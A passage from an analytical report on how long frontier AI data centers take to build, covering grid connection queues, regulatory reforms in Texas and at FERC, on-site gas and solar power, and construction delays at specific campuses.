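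Newkirk and colleagues therefore estimate a data center's wait from how long power plants wait. For each region, they take the median time from a plant's application to its commercial operation, using data from 2018 to 2023, and assume that a data center would wait equally long. The estimated wait ranges from 2.5 years in Maine to 5 years, depending on the state, and is three years in East Texas and Georgia.

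The authors acknowledge that waits for large customers may differ systematically from those for power plants, and that a regional median hides local differences. They don't say in which direction the error goes, and there are reasons to expect both:

- The figure may be too high, because it includes the time to finance and build the power plant itself. A plant can also be late for reasons that have nothing to do with the grid.
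- It may be too low, because most power plants are much smaller than a gigawatt campus and need smaller upgrades. The data also end in 2023, before most of the rush of data center requests.

Another set of estimates gives an idea of how large the error could be. Song and colleagues list lead times for data centers from planning to grid connection:

| Region | Years |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 10 |
| Tokyo | 10 |
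| Frankfurt | 7 |
| London | 7 |
| Virginia | 7 |
| Atlanta | 5 |
| Singapore | 4 |
| Sydney | 3 |
| Dallas | 2.5 |
| Mumbai | 2 |

Atlanta's five years is two more than Newkirk and colleagues assume for Georgia, and Virginia's seven is above the top of their range. The longer figures may partly reflect planning time before the application. The two sources nearly agree on Texas. An estimate for a US site could easily be off by two years, so a developer would do better to ask the local utility than to rely on a regional median.

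The longest waits abroad are in places where the network is full. A ten-year wait would be too long for a company trying to build a frontier cluster this decade. Amsterdam has paused new data center projects because its grid can't supply more large customers. Since January 2026 the Netherlands has also given priority to housing, hospitals, schools and defense, which presumably leaves data centers near the back of the queue. Song and colleagues report that Denmark and Canada had also paused new applications, although the Canadian operator they examined covers only Alberta.

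### Why so many requests are speculative

In April 2026 ERCOT was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 GW, while the record demand on its grid is about 85 GW. By June the requests had reached 438 GW, nearly 89% of that for data centers, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). Across the United States, Knuhtsen and colleagues count more than a terawatt of requests, about twice as much as they counted in December 2025.

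Most data centers in the queue for a grid connection will never be built, because applying costs little and a place in the queue can be very valuable. Many grid operators have traditionally handled applications first come, first served, which rewards developers for applying before they have a customer or financing. A developer planning one campus can also apply at several sites and keep only the one that can be connected soonest.

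Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that 311 GW of the requests in Texas are "phantom" demand. Data centers accounted for over 87% of the 410 GW requested, or about 357 GW, so their estimate would leave roughly 46 GW of serious data center projects, which is still more than half of the state's record peak demand.

Speculative requests delay serious ones because engineers have to study both, and each study depends on the projects ahead in the queue. Suppose a line has 800 MW of spare capacity and three developers each request 500 MW. The first project fits, the second needs a 200 MW upgrade, and the third needs another 500 MW. If the first developer withdraws, the second project no longer needs an upgrade and the third needs only 200 MW, so the engineers have to redo both studies.

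### Senate Bill 6 and batch studies in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, makes it harder to join the queue without a real project. Large customers have to prove that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for the study, and accept terms that let the grid operator cut their power. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings began to slow as a result, but the queue still grew by about 28 GW between April and June. The fee alone can't deter many developers, since it is the same for a 1 GW request as for a much smaller one. Proof of site control is probably the better filter, because a developer has to pay for land or an option for every proposed site.

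On June 18, 2026, Texas regulators also approved a switch from studying projects individually to studying qualifying projects together in batches. In the example above, engineers would see at once that the three campuses need 700 MW more than the line can carry. They could then plan a single upgrade, or divide the line's 800 MW among the three campuses until the upgrade is ready.

The first round, Batch Zero, covers projects of 75 MW or more that have completed at least some of the earlier study process. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) divides them into two groups. Many projects with finished studies count as "base load" and keep the capacity they had already received. The others are "studied load", and how much capacity they get depends on what the network can reliably supply.

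LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, a page from a private tracker of ERCOT's rules, gives the schedule that ERCOT's board approved in June:

- On August 31, 2026, ERCOT would fix the list of projects in Batch Zero.
- On April 9, 2027, it would announce how many megawatts each project gets.
- Customers would then sign an interconnection agreement and commit money, which makes their allocation firm.
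- Projects that missed Batch Zero would wait for Batch 1, for which ERCOT might start preparing its network model in June 2027.

A project that narrowly missed the first deadline would therefore lose at least nine months before the next study even began.

The schedule's April 2027 date now looks doubtful. On August 3, Governor Abbott ordered the audit that led to the Texas pause on new grid connections. Developers must disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community, and those who don't could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT then announced that it would miss an August 7 deadline for classifying the projects and would ask regulators for an exception (Soos, 2026, *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*).

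The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is close to the figure of about 46 GW of serious projects implied by SemiAnalysis's numbers, though the two firms may not be counting the same projects. Texas had some of the shortest waits in the country, and estimates of 2.5 or 3 years were made before the audit.

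### New federal rules

In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked FERC to standardize how large customers connect to the grid. FERC responded on June 18, 2026, with orders to the six regional grid operators it oversees. ERCOT isn't one of them. FERC gave the operators 60 days to justify their existing rules or propose better ones in five areas:

- How large customers apply and how operators study their requests
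- Who pays for upgrades
- Data centers that share a site with a power plant
- Service for customers who can reduce their demand when the grid is short
- Power plants built to supply a large customer nearby

FERC has proposed defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69,000 volts. Every frontier campus far exceeds the 50 MW threshold.

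The June orders did not themselves change any rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). They also left out areas without a regional grid operator (Bracewell, 2026). Those areas include most of the Southeast, so a campus near Atlanta would see no direct benefit.

The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). In the version Bielak presented in August, the first three months consist of three to five short rounds. In each round, PJM estimates the cost of the upgrades a project needs, and the developer must put up money for a growing share of that cost or withdraw. By the end of the third month, the developer has committed security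 for the full estimated cost and could lose it by withdrawing.

This would screen out speculators far more effectively than a flat fee. If upgrades cost as much per gigawatt as in Buckeye's figures, the developer of a 1 GW campus would have to put up about $1.2 billion within three months. Few speculators could do that, though a small developer with a good site might not be able to either.

PJM's one-year target covers only its own review of the wider network, not the full time it takes to get connected. Bielak notes that the local transmission owner's process stays the same, and the new equipment still has to arrive. Ghosh and colleagues doubted in July that connections for large customers would improve much within two to three years, partly because national reliability standards are still being written. That seems about right, since FERC must approve the proposals before anyone can use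 them.

### Accepting occasional cuts in supply

A customer with a firm connection can draw its full power at any hour of the year. Engineers therefore check whether the network could supply it during the hour of highest demand, even if there is spare capacity the rest of the time. A customer with a flexible, or non-firm, connection agrees to use less when the network is short of capacity, so it can start drawing power before all the network upgrades are complete.

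An analysis cited by Song and colleagues found that the US power system could take on 76 GW of new load, about 10% of national peak demand, with curtailment of 0.25%. This suggests that a shortage lasting a few hours a year holds up many projects, though a particular substation may still lack room.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a standard model of a transmission network, simulating three data centers over every hour of a year. The network could support 4,635 MW of data centers that never adjusted their demand. Delaying some computing jobs raised this by 21%, and moving user requests between the three sites raised it by 5%. Doing both raised it by 34%, without any new lines. Only delaying jobs is of much use for a training cluster. Operators can pause a training run and resume it later, although this leaves very expensive chips idle. They can't easily move it to another site, because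 its chips constantly exchange data.

SPP already offers a flexible service, which FERC accepted on June 5, 2026. For up to seven years, a large customer can take whatever power the network has available while the customer secures enough generation and the utility finishes the upgrades. SPP can cut the supply when necessary. The time limit is meant to push customers toward a firm connection.

PJM has had more difficulty. In January its board chose an approach called "connect and manage", under which large customers who bring no new power plants could connect but would face power cuts before an emergency (PJM, 2026). FERC rejected most of the resulting plan on October 9, finding that the rules for cutting off these customers intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The November filings also cover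 flexible service, so PJM may still end up with a version of it.

A flexible connection removes the wait for upgrades elsewhere on the network, but the campus still needs its own substation. Transformers take 36 to 52 months and new lines 48 to 96, so the saving could be anywhere from nothing to five years. It would be largest at a site that already has a substation but sits behind a congested line. At a site that needs a substation but no new lines, the campus would still have to wait for transformers, so accepting power cuts would save little or no time.

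## Generating power on site

A developer can avoid most of the wait for the grid by building a power plant next to the data center. The plant supplies the campus at medium voltage, around 13,200 volts, so the campus doesn't need the large transformers and high-voltage breakers that take years to arrive. As long as the campus stays off the grid, nobody has to study its effect on the regional network either.

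Some developers use an on-site plant until the grid connection is ready. Others plan to operate without the grid, as Vantage does at Shackelford. Either way, the developer depends on equipment makers, pipeline companies and air regulators instead of the utility.

### The options and how long they take

Most on-site plants use natural gas. A gas turbine burns it to spin a shaft. Large turbines produce 100 MW or more each, while aeroderivative turbines, which manufacturers adapt from jet engines, produce about 30 to 60 MW. Gas engines have pistons, like truck engines, and produce 5 to 18 MW. Fuel cells, which Project Jupiter plans to use, also run on gas. The main alternative to gas is solar panels with batteries.

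| Option | Delivery | Construction | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | Around 2031 for new orders | About 18 months after delivery | Turbine backlog, pipeline, air permit, contractors |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 18 to 24 months | One day to six months after delivery | Growing backlog, pipeline, air permit |
| Gas engines | Within the 24-month total | About 24 months in total | Pipeline, air permit |
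| Fuel cells | Within the 8-to-14-month total | 8 to 14 months in total, if Oracle meets its 2027 target for Project Jupiter | Pipeline, limited supply |
| Solar panels with batteries | 9 to 15 months for the batteries | About 24 months in total | Land, long cloudy periods |

The totals for engines and fuel cells are the least certain. The engine total comes from a proposed schedule, and the fuel cell total comes from a company target that is already in doubt because of the missing pipeline.

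#### Large turbines

In October 2025 the manufacturer GE Vernova (2025) reported orders and reservations for 62 GW of gas turbines. On its July 2026 earnings call, GE Vernova (2026) put the total at 116 GW, almost six years of output at its new rate of 20 GW a year. The company plans to make 30 GW a year by 2030, but expects that by the end of 2026 it will have sold most of its production through 2030 and over half of 2031's. Jaffe (2026), an energy writer at the power-industry training company EUCI, puts the backlogs of two competitors at 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW of large turbines for Mitsubishi.

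A large turbine that ships in 2030 or 2031 may not produce power until 2032 or 2033, because installing and testing it takes about 18 months. A company that orders one now could therefore wait around six years for power, longer than for many grid connections, so large turbines save time only for companies that reserved them years ago.

Reserving a turbine doesn't guarantee a finished plant. In March, GE Vernova (2026) told investors that customers took 6 to 18 months to turn a reservation into an order, and that some weren't yet sure of their fuel supply. The company waits for a firm schedule that covers the pipeline and the construction contractor before it counts a turbine as ordered.

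Price is a smaller obstacle. An analyst put US turbine orders at $2,500 per kilowatt, an estimate that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, considered realistic, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. At that price, a gigawatt would cost $2.5 billion, less than 7% of the cost of the campus it supplies.

#### Small turbines and engines

Aeroderivative turbines arrive much sooner, in 18 to 24 months according to Ghosh and colleagues. They say one mobile model of about 30 MW can be ready within a day of reaching the site. A larger model takes a month. GE Vernova says commissioning could take six months. The shorter times probably assume that the foundations, gas pipes and cables are already in place.

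Waits for small turbines may also get longer. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova received orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines and shipped 16. At that shipping rate, those orders would take almost a year to fill.

A gigawatt requires at least 56 gas engines of the largest size that Ghosh and colleagues list, or 200 of the smallest. Because each unit is small, developers can start the first engines before the rest arrive, and one breakdown removes very little power. Developers can also combine engines and turbines so that they don't depend on a single manufacturer. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, six small turbines and 20 engines together produce 340 MW.

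Shackelford, which will run on gas engines, fits the table's 24-month total when measured from land clearing to the first operational building. However, Vantage may have ordered the engines before it cleared the land.

#### Fuel cells and solar power

At Project Jupiter, fuel cells made the air permit easier to get but left the developers waiting for a pipeline. GE Vernova is developing its own fuel cells and spent 2026 testing how long they last. It plans to start commercial discussions in 2027, so it won't add much to the supply of fuel cells soon.

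Solar panels need neither a pipeline nor an air permit for burning fuel. Their main disadvantage is the land they take up. Newkirk and colleagues assume 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels. If panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, which is typical of a sunny site, supplying a steady gigawatt takes at least 4 GW of panels, covering about 16,700 acres (26 square miles), more than the area of Manhattan. The developer would need still more panels to get through cloudy weather.

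### Starting on gas and adding the grid later

On-site power and a grid connection can be stages of the same project. Ghosh and colleagues proposed such a plan in July 2026:

1. **At about 24 months,** the first buildings open on gas turbines, gas engines or both, with batteries alongside. The substation consists only of medium-voltage equipment.
2. **At about 36 months,** contractors have installed the main transformer and the high-voltage breaker, and engineers test them. The campus still runs on its own power.
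3. **At 48 to 60 months,** the grid connection is ready and becomes the main supply. The developer removes some of the generators and uses their breakers to connect more buildings. The rest stay as backup.

The plan brings the first power forward by two to three years because the developer places early orders for equipment with long delivery times and opens the first buildings without waiting for it.

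The 36-month date is a best case, since main transformers take 36 to 52 months to arrive, but a late transformer would do little harm. If it arrived at 45 months and the grid connection wasn't ready until 60, it would cause no delay as long as the tests took less than 15 months. Even if it did delay the grid connection, training would continue in the buildings that already had power.

The first date has much less slack. If the turbines take 24 months to arrive, no time is left to install them, and GE Vernova's six months of commissioning would push the opening to month 30. The equipment list also leaves out the gas pipeline, which has become the main obstacle at Project Jupiter, so the 24-month figure is most realistic for a site that already has enough gas.

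Keeping some generators after the campus connects to the grid protects it from power disturbances. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia caused several drops in voltage, and data centers drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid and switched to their own power. A training cluster without enough backup power would have to stop and restart from its last saved copy of the model.

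### Why training needs batteries beside the turbines

During training, all the chips calculate and then pause together to exchange results. They also stop occasionally while the system saves a copy of the model. Their power use drops during each pause and jumps back within milliseconds. A network problem can leave them idle for several seconds. These swings would partly cancel out across many unrelated jobs, but in one large training run they happen at the same time.

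Turbines take one to ten seconds to respond to a change in demand. If demand suddenly falls, a turbine briefly supplies more energy than the chips use, and the surplus makes its generator spin faster. This raises the frequency of the electricity, which is normally 60 hertz in the United States. When demand jumps, the generator slows down and the frequency falls. Repeated changes also strain the shaft and shorten the turbine's life.

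Ghosh and colleagues simulated this for a 300 MW off-grid campus. They scaled up the power use of one Nvidia server during training to represent the campus, so its demand swung between about 200 and 300 MW. Each turbine could supply roughly 40 MW.

| Power supply | Result |
|---|---|
| Eight turbines | Frequency rose as high as 61.5 hertz |
| Ten turbines | Smaller swings, but still unsuitable |
| Nine turbines and 50 MW of grid-following batteries and solar | Large swings continued |
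| Four turbines and 200 MW of grid-forming batteries and solar | Voltage and frequency stayed within limits |
| 350 MW of grid-forming batteries and solar | Frequency stayed between 59.9 and 60.25 hertz |

The type of battery control made a large difference. Grid-following equipment copies the voltage and frequency that the turbines produce, including any swings. Grid-forming equipment sets its own voltage and frequency and maintains them by raising or lowering its output within about a tenth of a second, so the turbines can adjust slowly.

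Treating every server as identical probably exaggerates the swings. The simulation also tests only stability, so it doesn't show that each combination has enough energy for a whole day. Four turbines can produce about 160 MW, but the campus always uses at least 200 MW, so the batteries and solar panels would have to supply the difference even at night. A campus without much solar power would need more turbines to meet the average load and batteries to handle the swings.

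Operators can reduce the problem with software that, on some chips, sets a minimum power level and limits how quickly consumption rises or falls, although keeping idle chips busy to maintain that minimum wastes electricity. Small batteries or capacitors in the racks can absorb the fastest changes. Adding turbines also helps, as the ten-turbine simulation showed, but it costs more and makes an air permit harder to get.

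Batteries shouldn't lengthen the schedule. Delivery takes 9 to 15 months, so batteries ordered on the same day as the turbines will arrive at least three months before them.

### Putting a price on delay

Solar electricity from an off-grid plant usually costs more than grid electricity, but the plant may be ready years earlier. In November 2026 Newkirk and colleagues published a model that puts both differences into one number. It covers 4,317 locations in the continental United States and compares four ways to power the same data center:

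- Solar panels and batteries with alternating-current (AC) distribution, as in an ordinary building
- Solar panels and batteries with direct-current (DC) distribution
- Gas turbines with diesel backup
- A grid connection

The data center holds 100,000 H100 chips and needs up to 131 MW. The off-grid plants must supply its full demand in at least 99% of the hours in a year.

Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current. An AC system converts the electricity to alternating current for distribution and then back for the chips, which requires extra equipment and loses energy. The DC system avoids these conversions and is 18% cheaper on average, a saving of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. In West Texas, it costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 33 cents for the AC system.

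Newkirk and colleagues assume that solar power with batteries takes 24 months. They assume that a gas plant takes 40 months to build with a simple turbine design, or 42 months with a combined-cycle design, which uses the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine. They also assume that turbines take 36 months to arrive and that 30% of the construction has to wait for them. The total is 36 + 0.3 × 40 = 48 months for a simple turbine plant, and about half a month more for a combined-cycle plant. For the grid, they use the regional waits of 2.5 to 5 years described in the previous section.

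#### The speed-adjusted cost of energy

The ordinary way to compare power plants is to divide their lifetime costs by the electricity they deliver. Newkirk and colleagues add the rent that the chips could have earned before the power arrived:

Value of lost compute = number of chips × rental price per chip-hour × hours without power

Speed-adjusted cost = Σ [(C + O + V) ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ Σ [E ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

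For each year t, C is the construction cost, O the operating cost, V the value of lost compute and E the electricity delivered. The discount rate r is 7%, so costs and electricity count for less the later they come. The extra half year treats each year's amounts as if they came in the middle of that year.

Newkirk and colleagues use a market rental price of $2.40 per chip-hour. They argue that a company getting less value than this from its own chips should rent them out instead. For 100,000 chips, a year of delay costs:

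100,000 × $2.40 × 8,760 hours = $2.1 billion

The construction times then lead to very different losses, before discounting:

| Power supply | Time until power | Lost rent |
|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries | 2 years | $4.2 billion |
| Gas, faster case | 3 years | $6.3 billion |
| Gas, standard case | 4 years | $8.4 billion |
| Grid | 2.5 to 5 years | $5.3 billion to $10.5 billion |

Each chip, with its share of the server, draws about 0.9 kW. Even at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour of electricity costs about 25 cents, roughly a tenth of the chip's hourly rent. Each year of delay adds roughly 20 cents per kilowatt-hour when its cost is spread over 25 years of electricity at a 7% discount rate.

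#### Which option comes out cheapest

The grid is generally the cheapest option if the comparison leaves out the value of lost compute. When that value is included, solar with DC distribution is cheapest at 85% of locations and the grid at the other 15%. Gas is cheapest almost nowhere. Where gas is cheap, grid electricity is usually cheap too, because gas plants often set the price of electricity.

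The grid does best where electricity is cheap and the wait is short. In East Texas and Georgia, industrial electricity costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and the assumed wait is three years. That is a year longer than solar takes, and the delay adds about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total of about 26 cents is slightly less than DC solar costs even in sunny West Texas. The grid is also cheaper in Maine, where solar power is expensive and the wait is the shortest in the model.

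Newkirk and colleagues also tried a case in which gas plants take three years to build. Solar remains cheapest at about 55% of locations. Gas is cheapest at 35%, mostly in places with little sun and slow grid connections, and the grid is cheapest at 9%. A one-year difference in construction time therefore changes the cheapest option for more than a third of the country.

### How well the assumptions hold up

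#### Idle chips

The formula includes rent for all 100,000 chips from the first day of construction. But a company that expects to wait four years for power would keep its money and buy newer chips later.

At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, the 100,000 chips would cost roughly $2.8 billion, or 63 cents per chip-hour over five years. Subtracting this from the rent leaves $1.77 per chip-hour. The company would also save about 25 cents per chip-hour in electricity, which reduces the real loss to about $1.50.

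Newkirk and colleagues calculated the chip-hour value at which solar and the grid would cost the same. The median across all locations was $1.61, so at $1.50 solar would be cheaper than the grid at slightly fewer than half of them. The 85% result depends heavily on treating the chips as already bought.

For a leading AI developer, though, market rent may understate the cost of delay. If its cluster opens a year late, it could release a model after its competitors do, and it can't easily rent chips elsewhere if it needs 100,000 of them on one network. Newkirk and colleagues make a similar point about companies that only train their own models.

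#### A constant rental price

The model keeps the rental price at $2.40 an hour throughout construction, but rents for a particular chip tend to fall as better ones come out. If they fell by 30% a year, an H100 would rent for $1.18 an hour in the third year and 58 cents in the fifth. A company that chooses a five-year grid connection over a two-year solar plant loses the rent from the third through fifth years.

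Newkirk and colleagues expect the value of speed to rise because a company opening in the third year would probably install newer chips, which do more work with the same electricity and earn more rent. They also tested prices from $1 to $4, and the preferred option changed in many places across that range.

#### Waiting times for the grid

The grid waits are also uncertain by two years. Each year of waiting adds roughly 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so this uncertainty would outweigh the difference in electricity prices at many locations. In the model, grid power is cheaper in Georgia, but Song and colleagues' five-year wait for Atlanta would add about 40 cents to its cost and probably make solar cheaper.

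#### Building solar power in two years

The 24-month estimate for solar comes from an earlier study and industry experts. Some of the DC safety equipment isn't yet on the market, design standards are unfinished, and nobody has demonstrated the complete system at more than 100 MW. The model also assumes developers can get land without delay, which is hard to believe for sites of thousands of acres.

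A developer could avoid the equipment problem by using AC distribution. It would cost about 9 cents more per kilowatt-hour on average, less than half the cost of a year's delay. Land is the more serious problem, especially for campuses of a gigawatt or more.

### Why most builders chose gas

The developers of most of the off-grid campuses described so far, including Shackelford, Project Jupiter and the Microsoft site that Chevron plans to supply, have chosen gas. xAI also used gas turbines to start its first cluster quickly. Data centers account for about 20% of GE Vernova's contracts, or about 23 GW of turbines.

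These companies can often get gas power sooner than Newkirk and colleagues' model assumes. The model includes only turbines and allows 36 months for delivery. Ghosh and colleagues give 18 to 24 months for small turbines, and developers can also use engines or rent turbines. If gas and solar plants both take about two years, the value of lost compute is the same for both, so the plant with cheaper electricity is the better choice.

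Large campuses that generate their own power usually use gas. The cost of solar power per kilowatt-hour hardly changes with the size of the plant, while gas power gets considerably cheaper as plants get larger. In eastern Colorado, gas costs the same as DC solar at about 30 MW and less above that, and a frontier campus is many times larger than 30 MW.

Gas can also keep a campus running through a week of bad weather. A solar plant needs enough panels and batteries for the longest cloudy period, even if they go partly unused for the rest of the year. Newkirk and colleagues compare a site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets almost the same amount of sunlight over a year. Solar power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site. In Houston, gas is cheaper than solar for any plant that has to run more than 77% of the time.

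Gas plants need much less land and remain useful as backup after the site connects to the grid. GE Vernova says that some customers order small turbines to start early and large ones to replace them in the 2030s. These customers pay for two power plants, but at the model's rental price, a gigawatt of H100s would earn about $16 billion a year. Turbines at $2,500 per kilowatt would cost about two months of that rent.

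The advantage depends on how many small turbines, engines and rental units are available. Newkirk and colleagues expect continued construction to use up the rental turbines. Demand for new equipment is still growing. *GE Vernova* (2026), a German market report, puts the company's third-quarter orders at $29.3 billion, up 96%, although this includes grid and wind equipment. If small gas plants took three years instead of two, each gigawatt would lose another $16 billion in rent, and solar would look better at sunny sites with enough land.

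## Constructing and equipping the buildings

Putting up a data center's walls and roof often takes less time than installing the equipment inside. At Abilene, the first building's shell took about six months, and the rest of the work on that building took about ten.

### From bare ground to a hall ready for racks

A data hall is a room that holds racks, and one building may contain several. Contractors build a hall in roughly this order:

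1. Crews level the ground, compact the soil, and dig trenches for drains, water pipes and cables.
2. They pour concrete foundations and a floor strong enough for heavy racks. Rain and high wind can stop this work.
3. Cranes put up a steel frame or precast concrete walls, which arrive from a factory ready-made. Once the roof is on, people can work inside in any weather.
4. Electricians install transformers that lower the voltage again, from about 13,200 volts to a few hundred. They add switchgear (cabinets of large switches and breakers), backup generators, and batteries that cover the seconds before the generators start.
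5. Pipe fitters connect the chillers outside to heat exchangers near the racks. On the other side of the heat exchangers, a separate loop carries clean liquid to the chips. The fitters check the pipes for leaks and flush out dirt, which could block the narrow channels in the metal plates on the chips.
6. Engineers commission the hall. They start each machine separately and then test everything together, using large electric heaters called load banks in place of the missing servers. They also cut the main supply on purpose to see whether the batteries and generators take over.

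The earlier stages overlap a great deal. Electricians can start at one end of a building while roofers work at the other. The final test has to wait until nearly everything is in place, so one late chiller or breaker can delay an otherwise finished hall.

Satellite images don't show wiring or pipes, so outsiders know little about how long each indoor stage takes. By default, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, which covers all of these stages as well as the racks and network.

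Two examples suggest that 150 days is on the short side. OpenAI's early training at Abilene began about seven months after the first shell was complete. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* cites a state filing that allows nine months, from September 2026 to the end of May 2027, to fit out a hall in an existing building in Denton, Texas. The building covers about 27,700 square feet, half the size of an American football field, and the work will cost $110 million and add 20 MW of IT power. Fitting so much equipment into so small a space helps explain why equipping a building takes longer than putting up its shell.

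### Why estimates range from 12 to 36 months

Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Sightline Climate, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects, cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Song and colleagues put construction at 18 to 36 months. Chmura, an economics consultancy, cites a workforce study that gives the same range for a single building, and adds that a large campus can take decades.

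According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt (2026) reports times ranging from just over one year to about 3.6 years across the sites in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI follows campuses until they reach a gigawatt, so the longest times may include the construction of several buildings.

The ranges differ partly because counting from the first foundations leaves out months of earthworks. They also cover different projects, since a general estimate has to include slow sites and inexperienced builders, while the campuses that trackers follow tend to have wealthy tenants who want to move quickly. Abilene's first building took about 16 months from land clearing and Shackelford's should take 24, so either range can fit a frontier campus.

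Construction has also become faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used weekly satellite monitoring to track 138 US projects due to open in 2025, with a combined capacity of 9 GW. The median build was five months shorter than in SynMax's older data, although the company doesn't publish the median. Estimates based on projects from a few years ago could therefore be about five months too long.

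SynMax also found that large campuses were built as fast as smaller facilities. That finding is weaker, because smaller facilities made up only 6% of the sample. SynMax's median excludes extreme delays, and the company sells forecasts based on this data.

### Nebius in New Jersey

The cloud company Nebius rents a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, with a planned capacity of 300 MW. The developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025 it set out to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, using precast concrete and a lot of prefabricated equipment. Nebius names a local company, Northeast Precast, as the lead builder.

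The dates below come from Knuhtsen and colleagues, except for the first and last, which come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Land clearing began for the first two buildings |
| March 2025 | DataOne promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year |
| June 2025 | DataOne moved the first delivery to August |
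| September 2025 | An executive said the 50 MW building was about to be delivered, while chillers for only 25 MW were going onto the roof |
| October 2025 | The first 25 MW was ready |
| Mid-December 2025 | Chillers for the other 25 MW were still not in place |
| January or February 2026 | The full 50 MW was ready, by SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| July 2026 | Capacity was still 50 MW, and additional chillers stood on the ground, apparently unconnected |

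The executive blamed late suppliers for the work taking six months instead of four. Installing and commissioning the electrical and cooling equipment then took much longer than building the shell, which had gone up very quickly. DataOne handed over the building in two halves, so 25 MW was in use while workers installed the remaining chillers.

Knuhtsen and colleagues put the total at 10 to 11 months, counting from March 2025, and call that very fast by industry standards. Counting from land clearing, the first 50 MW took about 20 months, longer than Abilene's first building took, even though that building draws about twice as much power. The land may have sat idle for part of 2024, but a company starting with an uncleared site shouldn't expect to finish in 10 to 11 months.

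### Core Scientific in Denton

Core Scientific's campus in Denton had a head start because it was already a bitcoin mine with buildings and a power supply. The company began converting it in November 2024 for CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave probably supplies the site's capacity to OpenAI.

Core Scientific's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2024 Earnings Presentation* (2025) promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025 and about 590 MW by the end of 2026, across all its sites. The campus in Denton was the largest of them, and it fell behind for several reasons:

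- The 70 MW expansion and a redesign for Nvidia's new GB200 chips led to the permitting problems described earlier.
- Rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days in the summer of 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) summarizes.
- Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer explosion also disrupted the supply of equipment.

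A satellite image from late October 2025 showed several buildings without chillers, a clear sign that they would not open that year. Epoch AI's figures show how the capacity in use grew:

| Date | IT power in use |
|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | 8 MW |
| End of December 2025 | 67 MW |
| Early March 2026 | 131 MW |
| Early July 2026 | 262 MW |

At the end of December, about half the campus had electricity but only a quarter of its eventual 262 MW was in use, so the gap was evidently not caused by a lack of electricity. CoreWeave was filling the finished halls quickly and had more than 16,000 chips running by mid-January, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). In its fourth-quarter 2025 results, Core Scientific said it expected to reach 590 MW across all its sites by early 2027.

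The old mine allowed Core Scientific to open the first 8 MW within seven months. The seven buildings together took 20 months, about as long as new construction, partly because the company was also adding buildings around the existing ones.

The campus reached 262 MW about six months after the deadline for 250 MW company-wide, and bad weather accounts for only 60 days of that delay. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that an experienced operator would have allowed for such problems in the schedule. That seems fair for rain, but less so for a change in the chips' design.

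### How many projects run late

Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the large data centers due in 2026 to run late, according to Latitude Media. In 2025, 26% of 110 projects ran late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites a Financial Times report that SynMax's data pointed to possible delays at 40% of sites due in 2026. OpenAI and Oracle replied that their projects were on schedule.

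Knuhtsen and colleagues consider Sightline's figures far too pessimistic. Sightline counted about 5 GW under construction in the United States for 2026, but by SemiAnalysis's count the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that for themselves. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that Sightline mainly tracks publicly announced projects, many of them speculative. SemiAnalysis's forecast of hyperscalers' 2026 construction in North America had changed by only about 1% in six months.

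The objection to the sample is convincing. The stable forecast is weaker evidence, because SemiAnalysis sets its own dates and often rejects the companies' promised dates from the start. A project can therefore open when SemiAnalysis forecast and still be a year later than the company announced.

SynMax's two findings are also compatible. Builders can work five months faster than before and still miss their deadlines if they promise even more.

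### Shortages of electricians and other skilled workers

Electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of the cost of constructing a data center, according to an electricians' union cited by Fortune (2026). At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt for construction, electrical work would cost roughly $5 billion to $8 billion per gigawatt. The union has an interest in a high number, but even at 45%, construction would depend heavily on electricians. Construction executives told the Financial Times that sites lacked electricians and pipe fitters.

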